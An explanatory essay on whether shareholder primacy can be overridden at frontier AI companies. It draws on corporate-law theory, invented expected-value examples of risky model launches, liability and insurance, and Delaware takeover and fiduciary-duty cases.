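# Stakeholder capitalism and frontier AI: can shareholder primacy be overridden?

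## What do shareholder primacy and stakeholder capitalism mean?

Shareholder primacy is the view, and in part the legal rule, that directors should run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. Stakeholder capitalism is the view that directors should serve everyone the company materially affects, including workers, customers, suppliers and the public, for their own sake and not only when this benefits shareholders. American lawyers have debated the two views since at least the early 1930s.

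The dispute has since reached frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. OpenAI and Anthropic both rejected the ordinary for-profit form. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) attribute this to an explicit worry that a developer devoted only to profit would take the unsafe course whenever it earned more. Whether a legal arrangement can prevent that depends on who holds which powers inside a company.

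### Who does what in a company

A company is a legal person, able to own property and sign contracts in its own name. *The End of History for Corporate Law* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 2001) lists four more features that the standard company had in every major commercial country by about 1900. Investors can lose no more than they put in, they share ownership of the company, they can transfer their shares, and they leave management to a board.

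Shareholders typically hold a vote and a claim on whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else. They elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and oversees the managers who run the business. The company's founding document, called the charter or certificate of incorporation, sets its purpose, its classes of shares and the votes each class carries. A charter can give one class more votes than another, or reserve some board seats for it, so two companies that raised the same amount of money may be accountable to quite different people.

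Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for those whose interests they must serve. Much of the argument over shareholder primacy is about whose interests those are. Under the business judgment rule, courts generally don't second-guess a decision that informed, disinterested directors made in good faith.

### The case for shareholder primacy

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of shareholder primacy in a newspaper essay, *A Friedman doctrine* (Friedman, 1970). He argued that a corporate executive works for the owners and must run the business as they wish, which will generally mean making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. He allowed for exceptions, such as a corporation set up to run a hospital or a school, whose manager has a goal other than profit. He objected to executives who replace the owners' purpose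 with their own. A company whose investors bought in knowing that safety would come first looks more like the hospital than like the businesses he was attacking.

Friedman's main argument compares corporate responsibility to taxation. An executive who cuts pollution further than the law requires or profit justifies is spending money that belongs to shareholders, customers or workers, through lower returns, higher prices or lower wages. He is in effect levying a tax and deciding how to spend it. Democracies give that job to elected legislatures, constrained by courts and other checks, and nobody elected the executive. Being good at running a company also doesn't qualify him to judge how holding down a price will affect inflation, or how large a sacrifice is right. Friedman anticipated the objection that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics. He answered that people who say this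 have failed to persuade their fellow citizens and want to get their way undemocratically. An AI executive who thinks legislators are too slow to deal with catastrophic risk is making the same appeal to urgency that Friedman rejected.

Economists added an account of why managers need watching at all. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract in which a principal engages an agent and hands over some power to decide. The agent has interests of his own, and so the principal bears a cost:

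agency costs = monitoring expenditures + bonding expenditures + residual loss

Monitoring is what the principal spends to measure and control the agent, for example through budget limits and operating rules. Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee good behaviour. The residual loss is the money value of the remaining gap between the agent's decisions and those that would serve the principal best. Jensen and Meckling set out to describe how contracts come about, not to prescribe a duty, but a prescription is easy to draw from their account. Profit and share price are measurable, so a manager who answers for them is comparatively cheap to monitor, while a manager with a duty to everyone can defend almost any result by pointing to someone who benefited.

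Jensen and Meckling also regard the firm as a legal fiction that links contracts among individuals, and they call it seriously misleading to ask whether a firm has a social responsibility. One can accept this view without accepting shareholder primacy. The question "Will the company put safety first?" can't be answered without knowing which people decide and who can remove them.

Hansmann and Kraakman offer the most careful version of the case for shareholder primacy. They write that shareholders' interests deserve no more weight than anyone else's, but that making managers accountable to shareholders alone best serves society as a whole, because other bodies of law can protect everyone else: labour and pension law for workers, product safety and liability law for consumers, and environmental and tort law for the public. They also point to problems with the alternatives that countries had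 tried. In the mid-twentieth century, they argue, American managers with wide discretion tended to serve themselves and invest in low-value projects. In Germany, employees elect half of the supervisory board of every large company, and Hansmann and Kraakman thought that a workforce with such mixed interests made a poor governing body. State direction of business in postwar France and Japan had also lost its appeal. They concluded that no serious competitor to the shareholder model remained.

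All of this assumes that the other bodies of law work. Where they do not, a company can impose an externality, a cost (or benefit) to people who are not party to the decision, and accountability to shareholders will do nothing to stop it. McDonnell and Rozenshtein doubt that regulators can keep up with AI developers, who know more than regulators do and can move their research abroad.

### The stakeholder critique

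The American debate took shape during the Depression, between two law professors. In *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?*, Dodd (1932) argued that the law permits and encourages business mainly because it serves the community, and only secondarily because it enriches its owners. He pointed out that English-speaking courts had centuries earlier required every tradesman to provide adequate service at reasonable rates, a rule that survived for carriers and innkeepers. Shareholders of large companies had meanwhile become absentees, and many had never seen the property that produced their dividends. Dodd thought that any professional sense of public service in business would have to develop among managers, and that the law should leave them free to act on it. He acknowledged that managers might be too closely tied to capital, that less scrupulous competitors might make restraint impracticable,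 and that balancing conflicting groups might give managers dangerous powers.

Berle (1932) replied that Dodd was right about economics and social theory but wrong about practice. Managers did not accept responsibilities to the community, and Berle saw nothing that could make them. If the law weakened their duty to shareholders, their power would become absolute for all practical purposes, and they would use it to enforce their own claims. He argued that the law should therefore keep the duty until someone could offer "a clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else". Berle seems to have accepted Dodd's view by the 1950s, as Hansmann and Kraakman record, but stakeholder capitalism still has trouble meeting the condition he set in 1932.

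Freeman's *Strategic Management* (1984) did much to popularize the word "stakeholder." Freeman applies it to any group or individual "who can affect, or is affected by," what a corporation sets out to achieve. The book opens with an invented executive, Bob Collingwood, who in two weeks faces a hearing on plant closures, a consumer coalition, a demonstration against air pollution and a union contract, all while his sales are down 15 percent. Freeman wanted to help managers like him succeed, and he defined stakeholders broadly because a group that managers overlook might block their plans, whether or not they consider its demands legitimate. Because his concern is a group's effect on the company, he also says that managers must in practice be willing to ignore groups that currently have little or no effect on it. This approach offers little to people whom a company could harm but who cannot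 harm it back. The ethical case for stakeholders starts from the other half of the definition, the people a company affects.

The legal scholar Lynn Stout objected instead to how shareholder primacy depicts shareholders. She complains that it reduces investors to people "psychopathically indifferent to others' welfare", in a passage from *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012) that the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) quotes. Actual shareholders care about more than their portfolios. If many of them would give up some return to avoid serious harm, Friedman's premise that managers should do what the owners want no longer implies that managers should maximize profit. This is a strong objection to profit as the sole goal, but it leaves shareholders in charge and protects other people only as far as shareholders care about them.

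In August 2019, executives themselves seemed to accept the critique. Business Roundtable (2019), an association of chief executives of large American companies, announced that 181 of them had signed a new statement of corporate purpose. Every version of the association's principles since 1997 had endorsed shareholder primacy. The signers now committed to customers, employees, suppliers, communities and, last on the list, long-term value for shareholders.

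The newspaper version of Business Roundtable's *Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation* (2019), whose signers included the heads of Amazon and Apple, contains sentences that considerably change its meaning. It states that the long-term interests of all stakeholders are "inseparable", and that boards have fiduciary duties to their shareholders and must remain firmly committed to them. It adds that those duties fully align with the wider responsibility. It includes no guidance for directors when the interests diverge, because the signers assumed that in the long run they do not. Business Roundtable later explained that the best chief executives had long run their companies this way. On that reading, the statement committed them to little that was new, though evidence is needed to establish whether signers changed their conduct.

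### Care that pays and care that costs

The Roundtable's statement shows an ambiguity in most talk of stakeholders. A company may treat its workers well, or test its products more than the law requires, because this brings in more money over ten years, or it may do so knowing that its shareholders will end up poorer.

Friedman did not object to companies helping workers or communities when doing so increases profits. He wrote that a large employer in a small town may profit in the long run from paying for local amenities, since they attract good workers and may reduce pilferage. He considered it window dressing to call this social responsibility, but he declined to get very indignant about it. Dodd, on the opposite side of the debate, agreed that managers can accept social responsibility without departing from the traditional rule if it means only a more enlightened view of what benefits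 shareholders in the end.

Concern for other stakeholders tests shareholder primacy only when it costs shareholders money. The kind of override that matters for frontier AI is an arrangement that lets someone choose a course costly to shareholders and stops shareholders from reversing it. Outsiders will often find it hard to tell whether a decision costs shareholders money or benefits them in the long run. A board that makes a real sacrifice has every reason to describe it as an investment in reputation, and nobody can observe how the company would have done without it.

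### Permission, duty and control

Suppose an AI company has finished a model that should earn it a lot of money. A week before launch, its safety staff report behaviour they cannot explain and ask for six months to study it. A rival will probably launch in two months, and the board has to decide whether to wait.

Permission is about whether directors may delay a dangerous launch. They can usually justify the delay by saying that the launch would bring lawsuits and drive customers away, and under the business judgment rule a court will seldom question that reasoning. The case is harder when a board openly admits that it is waiting for the public's sake and that shareholders will never recover the money. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think that safety-minded managers have significant leeway, but that American law puts shareholders' returns first when safety and profit truly conflict, above all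 in Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated.

A duty would require the directors to wait, whereas directors who only have permission to wait can still launch. *Changing Corporate Purpose* (2026) describes the benefit corporation, a newer form of for-profit company, as a promise to close this gap by requiring managers to pursue some wider benefit rather than only allowing it. Berle's condition applies here because a duty that nobody can enforce is close to a permission. If only shareholders could sue over a premature launch, the people it endangers would have to rely on shareholders, who profit from the launch, to enforce the duty.

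Control is the power to replace the directors. Friedman asked of an executive who spends owners' money on social aims, "Will not the stockholders fire him?" Similarly, a board that lawfully delays a launch, even because it has to, can be replaced by directors who will launch the following week. In an ordinary company, shareholders hold this power. A charter can instead give it to a mission guardian, a person or body that investors do not choose and that has the power to put the company's mission ahead of profit.

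An override needs both permission and control. Even then it may fail without a duty to act, because a guardian with full power to delay the model may side with the investors and never use that power. Control also revives Berle's worry about accountability. As McDonnell and Rozenshtein observe, directors whom shareholders cannot remove may be hard for anyone to hold to account if they turn out to be self-dealing, incompetent or mistaken about the mission.

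Besides decisions about releasing models, the people in charge of OpenAI and Anthropic and more conventional competitors such as Google and Microsoft may also have to decide whether to pause work on more capable systems, whether to accept military uses and how much to spend on safety research. They may also receive an offer to buy the company. A sale can have more lasting effects than a late launch, which costs some months of revenue, because it can give the new owner control over every later decision.

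## Why might profit-seeking owners accept more AI risk than society would?

An AI company's shareholders collect the profit if a risky launch goes well, but other people would bear most of the damage from a large enough disaster. Limited liability means shareholders can lose only what they invested, so if the damage exceeds what the company is worth, the victims can take everything it owns and still not be fully compensated. Shareholders who weigh only their own gains and losses have no reason to count the uncompensated damage, so they may favour a launch that leaves the world worse off even when they judge the danger correctly.

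The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this among the market failures in AI, and adds that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Owners do have some reason to be careful. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), points out that a company that releases risky models may lose its reputation and its users' trust. It also acknowledges a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, so the argument rests on economic theory and evidence from other fields.

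In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, points out that companies pay out profits all the time, and that shareholders have often earned back more than they invested from companies that never made good the damage their products did. His examples of harmful products include asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol. He calls it nonsense to describe shareholders, as lawyers often do, as residual claimants who profit only after the company has paid everyone else.

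### An invented example

Suppose that releasing a model early earns a company $20 billion. There is a 1% chance that the model causes a disaster, which would make the company's shares, now worth $1 trillion, worthless and do $5 trillion of harm to outsiders. These are invented figures, and none of them is an estimate for a real company. In billions of dollars, the expected results are:

shareholders: 20 − 1% × 1,000 = +10

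society: 20 − 1% × (1,000 + 5,000) = −40

A board that serves only its shareholders will launch the AI system without counting the expected harm to outsiders. That harm is the $50 billion difference between the launch's expected value to shareholders and its expected value to society.

Shareholders gain from a launch if the chance of disaster is below 2% (20 divided by 1,000), but society gains only if it is below about 0.33% (20 divided by 6,000). Between those figures, the owners want a launch that society should refuse. Above 2%, they also want to wait, because they have a trillion dollars of their own at stake. A company with less to lose would accept more risk. If a rival worth only $50 billion could earn the same $20 billion, its shareholders would favour launching at any probability below 40%.

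The example leaves out another externality, the benefits to users. If early release were worth over $40 billion more to patients or customers than they paid for it, society would also gain from the launch. The example also assumes that the probability is known. In practice a board would have to guess, and one that wanted to launch could probably find a credible estimate below 2%.

### What legal liability changes

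Liability works well when the company can afford the damages and victims can win their cases. Suppose the danger is instead a 10% chance of an accident that does $300 billion of harm to outsiders and leaves the company's own business intact. Without liability, shareholders expect to gain $20 billion and society to lose $10 billion. If courts make the company pay in full, its shareholders also expect to lose $10 billion, and the board will wait. But if victims could prove only half of the harm, the company would expect to pay $15 billion and would launch.

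In the original example, liability changes nothing, because the disaster has already destroyed the trillion dollars the company might have used to pay damages. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls an injurer judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims fully. Large firms can be judgment-proof too, and the paper cites strong evidence of this effect in environmental liability.

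The standard remedy is compulsory insurance, which makes the company pay for the expected damage in advance through a premium that reflects the risk. The law has to require it because a company gains nothing by insuring against claims it could never pay. At a fair price, insuring $1 trillion of the outside harm would cost $10 billion and cancel the shareholders' expected gain. Insuring all $5 trillion would cost $50 billion and leave them with an expected loss of $40 billion, the same as society's.

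Probably no insurer could pay out on a $5 trillion policy. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear energy as the most direct parallel to frontier AI, and nuclear operators' liability is capped. The arrangement gets money to victims quickly, but an accident can do far more damage than the cap covers.

Strine would go further. He leans towards strict liability at first for companies whose AI harms others, so they would pay even if they had not been careless. Claims would pass up the chain of ownership until they reached a company able to pay, and if there were none, individual investors would be liable. He notes that limited liability is a human creation whose terms society can decide. His proposal would make shareholders take much more of the $5 trillion into account, though it would presumably also make AI companies much harder to finance.

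### Shareholders who care about more than money

Some economists think shareholder primacy can itself deal with part of the problem. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept Friedman's premise that managers should do what the owners want, but like Stout they doubt that owners want only money. The people who ultimately own companies also buy electric cars and fair-trade coffee. Hart and Zingales suggest that someone who would spend $100 to prevent $120 worth of pollution would want her company to do the same.

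Friedman argued that companies should make money and let shareholders give it away as they see fit. Hart and Zingales agree when a company can separate the profit from the good deed, as with charitable donations, but not when the same act produces both profit and damage. In their example, a Walmart shareholder worried about mass killings may achieve less by spending her dividends on gun control than the company would by not selling high-capacity gun magazines. A dangerous AI release is an even clearer case, because shareholders could not use their dividends to undo a disaster.

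They work out when a shareholder would vote for the harmless option:

λ > (profit from the harmful option − profit from the harmless option) / damage to others

Here λ is the weight, from 0 to 1, that a shareholder gives to damage to other people. In the paper's example, a company can make $100 cleanly or $150 while doing $60 of damage, so a shareholder votes for the clean option if her λ exceeds 5/6. In the invented AI example, early release adds $10 billion to expected profit and does $50 billion of expected damage to outsiders. A shareholder would then vote to wait if her λ exceeds 1/5, meaning she considers a stranger losing a dollar worse than losing 20 cents herself.

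Hart and Zingales therefore want companies to put broad policy questions to a shareholder vote, perhaps only after holders of 5% of the shares have backed a proposal. In *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), they argue that their theory explains better than the usual one why a growing number of shareholders press companies on environmental and social issues, sometimes at the expense of market value.

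Shareholder voting suits AI risk less well than it suits gun magazines. Hart and Zingales defend voting on the magazines because the question is a matter of preference and requires no managerial expertise. Whether a model has a 0.1% or a 3% chance of causing a disaster is a technical question, and the company will hold much of the evidence. Their theory also assumes that shareholders care about damage only when they feel responsible for it, so an investor who would vote against a harmful product will still pay full price for shares in a company that already sells it. This is one reason they expect takeovers to weaken companies' ethical commitments.

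They also raise, but do not settle, the question of whether shareholders should accept their company doing harm that a competitor would do anyway. If a clean company loses its market to a dirty rival, the rival may do more damage than the clean company would have done by compromising. An AI company that expects a rival to release a similar model in two months faces the same decision.

### Investors who own the whole market

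A universal owner is an investor with shares in most of the market, who therefore bears harms that one company does to others. Such an investor may oppose a dangerous launch without caring about strangers at all. Suppose that, of the $5 trillion of outside harm in the invented example, $2 trillion falls on other listed companies, and that a pension fund owns 5% of every company, including the AI developer. In billions of dollars, the fund expects:

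5% × [20 − 1% × (1,000 + 2,000)] = −0.5

The fund would refuse, even though the AI company's shareholders as a group expect to gain $10 billion on their shares in it. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities.

| Chance of disaster | The company's shareholders ($bn) | Universal owner with 5% ($bn) | Society ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +19 | +0.85 | +14 |
| 0.5% | +15 | +0.25 | −10 |
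| 1% | +10 | −0.5 | −40 |
| 3% | −10 | −3.5 | −160 |

Universal ownership narrows the gap but does not close it. At 0.5%, the fund would still approve a launch with an expected loss to society of $10 billion.

Most of the literature on universal owners is about climate change. *Universal Owners, Shareholder Primacy, and Stakeholderism* argues that these owners already bear the cost of an externality through the companies it hurts, and that public pension funds fit the idea better than index-fund managers such as BlackRock. According to *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita 2023), the legal scholar Madison Condon estimated that BlackRock would gain a net $3.4 billion by forcing Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%. Its stakes in the two oil companies would lose $6.3 billion, but its share of the avoided climate damage would be worth $9.7 billion.

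Tallarita thinks the idea is sound but will have little practical effect. Index funds invest mainly in listed companies, and many of those have a large shareholder who can resist the funds. Companies in which insiders own more than 20% of the shares make up 61% of the market value of the world's listed oil, gas and coal companies. These insiders often have much of their wealth in the one company.

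This is a serious problem in AI because startups usually answer to their founders, their investors or both, as Weiss describes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. A founder who owns 5% of the AI company in the example and nothing else expects to gain $0.5 billion from the launch, the same amount that the universal owner expects to lose. The founder may fear losing everything more than a diversified investor would, but that is a reason to protect the company and gives the founder no financial stake in the harm to outsiders. Employees who hold most of their savings in company shares are in the same position. Large technology companies that invest in AI startups often have other aims, such as early access to new technology.

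Listing a company on a stock exchange does not necessarily give universal owners control. Hart and Zingales mention Google and Facebook as companies whose founders kept voting control by using two classes of shares. Delaware law also does not require directors to look after shareholders' other investments.

Even a universal owner in full control would ignore the $3 trillion of harm that, in the example, falls outside listed companies. A death or a lost home affects a portfolio only if some company earns less because of it. Tallarita finds that India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people but provide only 8% of the revenues behind BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds. Small farmers grow most of the food in some countries, but their farms have no shares that an index could include. A universal owner might even gain from some harms, such as workers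 losing income because AI let listed companies spend far less on wages.

Investors also give little weight to the distant future. Tallarita reports that experts recommend discounting climate damage at 1% to 3% a year, whereas stock market investors use 7% or more. A loss of $1 trillion thirty years from now counts as about $550 billion today at a 2% rate, but about $130 billion at 7%.

### Would directors who serve everyone do better?

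Stakeholder capitalism would have directors count outsiders' losses whether or not any shareholder cares about them. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, want better protection for stakeholders but think this is the wrong way to provide it. Their main objection is that corporate leaders have strong incentives not to do more for stakeholders than benefits shareholders. One such incentive is pay, since 99% of S&P 500 companies give their directors substantial pay in shares. Bebchuk and Tallarita also argue that directors who are supposed to answer to everyone will in practice not be accountable to anyone. The usual proposals make directors less accountable to shareholders without giving anybody else a vote or the right to sue. Directors could then accept a lower bid for the company from a buyer who promises to keep them on, and say they did it for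 the employees, whether or not the employees would be better off.

Advocates of stakeholder governance reply that accountability to shareholders causes the problem. In the invented example, shareholders have good reason to replace a board that gives up $10 billion for the sake of strangers. Reformers can transfer power from shareholders to others, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest letting AI safety organisations or the government appoint some directors. Bebchuk and Tallarita doubt that mixed boards would work, because the majority can outvote any one group's directors and conflicting aims can lead to deadlock. Weiss adds that outsiders know less than the people who build the technology, and that unsafe decisions can come from failing to see a danger as well as from greed.

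These objections seem more damaging to a board that serves every group than to a mission guardian with one stated task. It is easier to tell whether a guardian has neglected safety than whether a board has struck a fair balance among workers, suppliers and towns. Someone still needs the power to remove a guardian who fails and enough information to recognise the failure.

Bebchuk and Tallarita also complain that stakeholder theory has no common measure for trade-offs. Directors would have to compare lower dividends with employees' peace of mind or the effect of jobs on local crime. They would also have to decide whether foreigners and future customers count, and whether to maximise the total benefit or share it fairly. Supporters mostly leave these decisions to directors' judgment. Colin Mayer, an Oxford professor who defends stakeholder governance, replies that leaders sometimes have to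 make hard choices without clear answers. Bebchuk and Tallarita respond that they raise the difficulty only to show how much depends on directors' discretion, even when the law requires them to balance stakeholders' interests.

Workers, customers, suppliers and the public would all suffer from a catastrophe, so the board does not have to rank their interests. It would still have to weigh a small chance of disaster against the good that an earlier release might do, and people who care equally about the public could disagree widely about both. A board that considers only shareholder value avoids this disagreement because it leaves out most of the harm.

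### Why not leave it to regulation?

Like Hansmann and Kraakman, Bebchuk and Tallarita would rather protect stakeholders through external regulation, including carbon taxes. A tax equal to the expected harm would make a company weigh that harm as society does, whatever its directors believed. Bebchuk and Tallarita also think stakeholder governance would do harm, because the hope that companies will restrain themselves makes legislators slower to act. Strine likewise puts external regulation first, and warns against trusting the developers of a new technology.

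Supporters of the stakeholder remedy reply that such rules are not yet in place and that AI is moving quickly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found that they held general-purpose AI developers and governance actors, such as regulators, primarily responsible for most risks. It describes the mandatory standards, enforcement and liability that other dangerous industries rely on as "nascent or absent" for AI. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that a government may be reluctant to restrain AI that it wants for military use. Companies also influence the rules, and Strine, despite his faith in regulation, thinks their political spending distorts it in the United States.

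A company's own staff will usually be the first to see that a model behaves dangerously, perhaps only days before its release. Unless the company shares that knowledge, a regulator can't act on it and an insurer can't use it to set a sensible premium. Courts can examine the evidence afterwards, but that is too late if the harm is irreversible. Someone inside the company with the power to stop the launch could act in time. That is a good reason to want such a person, but the company may not appoint someone willing to use the power.

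McDonnell and Rozenshtein favour combining the two approaches. Regulators could reward well-governed companies with lighter supervision, or place one or a few directors on their boards, who would learn what the company knows while there was still time to act on it. But like Bebchuk and Tallarita, McDonnell and Rozenshtein worry that an unusual governance structure may give regulators a false sense of security and lead them to supervise AI companies less than they should.

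## Does the law oblige directors to put shareholders first?

Delaware law requires the directors of an ordinary corporation to try to increase its long-term value for shareholders, and they may help other people only as a means to that end. But courts enforce this duty loosely, so a board that spends heavily on safety will rarely lose a lawsuit over it if the board can connect the spending to the company's future.

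In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Judge Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which tries the state's corporate disputes, distinguished two standards (Laster, 2024). The standard of conduct is what directors ought to do, which is to seek long-term value for shareholders. The standard of review is the test a court applies when someone sues them. This is usually the business judgment rule, which is much more lenient.

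### Companies that openly put something else first

In 1916, Ford Motor Company had a surplus of more than $100 million, and Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the shares, stopped paying special dividends. He wanted to cut the price of his cars, build a huge new plant and spread the benefits of industry to as many people as possible. John and Horace Dodge, who owned 10% and by then made their own cars, sued.

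In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court ordered the company to pay shareholders about $19 million, writing that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". But the court refused to stop the company from building a new plant, because judges are not business experts. Henry Ford lost on the payout largely because he talked as though the company had already made enough money. The company might have kept the $19 million too if he had argued that cheaper cars would bring in more customers, which was probably true.

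The Michigan ruling doesn't bind Delaware courts, and the case was partly about a majority owner withholding money from a minority. A Delaware court decided a similar dispute in 2010, in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. Craigslist, a classified advertising site that let people post most listings free, had only three shareholders (Chandler, 2010). Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster together held a majority and dominated the board, and eBay held 28.4%. In June 2007, eBay launched a competing site, Kijiji, in the United States.

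Newmark and Buckmaster responded by staggering the directors' terms so that eBay could not elect a director on its own, and by issuing new shares on terms that diluted eBay's stake. They also adopted a poison pill, a plan that lets other shareholders buy cheap new shares if an unwelcome buyer acquires too many. They defended the pill as a way to protect craigslist's culture of public service. According to *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, a summary of the ruling by the law firm Potter Anderson, the court upheld the staggered board but cancelled the pill and the share issue.

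*The eBay Decision* (Voss, 2010) describes *eBay v. Newmark* as the first Delaware ruling on whether a board could use a poison pill to protect a corporate culture for its own sake, apart from promoting shareholder value. Chandler ruled that directors who choose a for-profit company must promote its value for the shareholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017) reports that many commentators have taken this as decisive proof that shareholder wealth is the only lawful objective of a for-profit company.

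The ruling was narrower in practice. The court had other reasons for cancelling the pill, including that it was out of proportion to any threat eBay posed. It also did not order craigslist to charge for more of its listings, and Newmark and Buckmaster kept control of the company. The case arose only because eBay had bought a minority stake. If Newmark and Buckmaster had owned every share, there would have been no other shareholder to complain.

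### How much room there is for safety

Most decisions about AI safety are very different from the craigslist poison pill. A board that delays a model can cite the risk of lawsuits, lost customers and harsher regulation. Laster writes that directors can and should consider how a decision affects the economy and society when judging what will make the company valuable, because a pariah company will not stay valuable for long. Weiss concludes that the fear of shareholders suing directors over AI safety is largely overstated, even on a strict reading of shareholder primacy.

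The hypothetical launch from the previous section shows how far this discretion extends. Shareholders stood to gain from the launch if the chance of disaster was below 2%. No court will try to work out the true figure. If the directors consult their safety staff and conclude in good faith that the risk is 3%, waiting is in the shareholders' interest on that estimate, and the business judgment rule protects the directors even if the estimate is wrong.

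Suppose instead that they accept an estimate of 1% and record in the minutes that they are giving up $10 billion of expected value to protect strangers. They would then be making the same admission as Ford. In Delaware, good faith means trying to increase the company's value for its shareholders, so the business judgment rule protects directors who make a mistaken estimate, but not directors who pursue a different aim. A charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith.

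So the legal risk depends more on the reason a board gives than on what it does. Directors can reduce that risk by describing every precaution as an investment, but this is harder for a company that wants to tell the public, truthfully, that it would accept lower profits for safety. The board's discretion is also nearly useless to outsiders, because the same rule protects directors who launch after a short discussion and directors who wait.

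Startups have further protection from shareholder lawsuits. Weiss notes that investors can agree in advance not to sue, and that Silicon Valley investors rarely sue founders because it would damage their own reputations. People who buy shares on a stock exchange have signed no such agreement and have no reputation among founders to protect, so a company probably loses much of this protection when it goes public.

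### When the company is for sale

Directors have the least discretion when someone offers to buy control of the company. The two leading cases come from the takeover battles of the 1980s, and Laster recounts both in detail.

In *Unocal* (1985), Mesa Petroleum offered $54 a share in cash for enough shares of the oil company Unocal to reach 51%. It planned to pay everyone else in junk bonds with the same nominal value, which pressured shareholders to sell early. Unocal's board promised that if Mesa succeeded, the company would buy out the remaining shareholders, but not Mesa, with debt worth $72 a share. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld this defence. Because directors facing a takeover may be protecting their own jobs, the court replaced the ordinary business judgment rule with a stricter test. Directors had to show that, after a reasonable investigation, they believed in good faith that the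 bid threatened the company, and that their response was reasonable in relation to the threat.

The court also let directors consider the effect of a bid on creditors, customers, employees and "perhaps even the community generally". That phrase could encourage supporters of stakeholder capitalism, but the court soon limited the discretion it gave directors.

*Revlon* (1986) concerned the sale of the cosmetics company Revlon. The company had tried to fend off a bidder, Pantry Pride, by exchanging some of its shares for notes, a form of debt. The notes had fallen in price by the time the board agreed to sell to the investment firm Forstmann Little. Pantry Pride had bid $56.25 a share and announced that it would top any offer. The board still accepted $57.25 from Forstmann, which had promised to support the value of the notes, and gave Forstmann protections that in effect ended the auction.

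The Delaware Supreme Court found that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty. They could consider other groups only if doing so had "rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders", and helping noteholders could bring no such benefits once the shareholders were about to be bought out. From that point, the directors' job was to get the best price. This is a serious limit for a mission-driven company, because the usual justification for considering outsiders is that it benefits shareholders in the long run, and shareholders who sell for cash will no longer own part of the company.

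Twitter was in this position in 2022, when Elon Musk offered $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion. The board adopted a poison pill the next day, but accepted the offer less than two weeks later. When Musk tried to withdraw that summer, after technology shares fell, Twitter sued in Delaware to make him complete the purchase, which he did in October. The directors' duty was to secure the price, even though many people cared who would control the site.

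Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Twitter's sale to Musk as an illustration when he spoke to the Associated Press about Anthropic (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). He argued that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police the public square, they would have breached their fiduciary duties by refusing his offer, because it was so far above what their advisers said the company was worth.

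Delaware does not force a board to sell whenever someone offers more than the market price. In the *Airgas* case, as Laster recounts, the Court of Chancery let directors keep a poison pill in place against such an offer because they believed, after a reasonable investigation, that the company was worth more in the long run. Twitter's board could have tried the same argument against Musk's offer. But in Gadinis's example, it could not accept its advisers' valuation and still refuse the offer because of what Musk might do to users.

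An AI company's board would often be better placed to refuse a takeover offer than Twitter's was, because forecasts of AI profits vary so widely that directors could sincerely believe almost any offer was too low. But a large technology company might value an AI developer more highly than even the developer's own board does, and then the directors' distrust of the buyer would not be a lawful reason to refuse.

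### Shareholders who own everything else too

If most shareholders are the universal owners described in the previous section, they also own the rest of the market, so serving them may already mean protecting the economy. James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, made that argument in court.

McRitchie alleged that Meta's directors had pursued engagement on Facebook and Instagram at the expense of teenagers' mental health, among other things, and so had harmed the other investments of Meta's shareholders. Institutions held 75% of the publicly traded shares, and many were legally required to diversify, while Mark Zuckerberg had about $67.6 billion in Meta alone. McRitchie also pointed out that the board cited $5 billion of spending on safety, in a period when Meta spent $44 billion in a single year buying back shares.

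Laster dismissed the case in April 2024. He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company, not as employees, members of the public or owners of other companies. He thought this so basic that no Delaware court had needed to say it. In *Revlon*, for example, many of the noteholders were probably shareholders too, but the directors still could not favour them as noteholders.

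The pension fund in the earlier example therefore can't sue directors who approve the launch for failing to count its losses elsewhere, though it can vote against them. Laster also rejected McRitchie's proposal to apply his rule first to companies with an outsized effect on the economy, a category that would presumably include frontier AI developers.

Laster took the problem of externalities seriously but doubted that McRitchie's rule would solve it. An investor who owns every firm in an industry may gain if they all produce less and charge more, even though society loses. He also thought Delaware corporate law was the wrong tool for policing externalities, because companies that disliked the result could incorporate elsewhere. He preferred regulation, and noted that founders who wanted different duties could write them into the charter.

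### Is shareholder primacy a myth?

Lynn Stout argued that the legal duty to maximize profit hardly exists. No Delaware statute requires it. *Dodge* is an old case from another state, *Revlon* applies only when control is for sale, and in ordinary business the business judgment rule lets directors sacrifice profit for almost any purpose they can describe sensibly. On this view, managers who claim that the law forces them to put profit first are making excuses.

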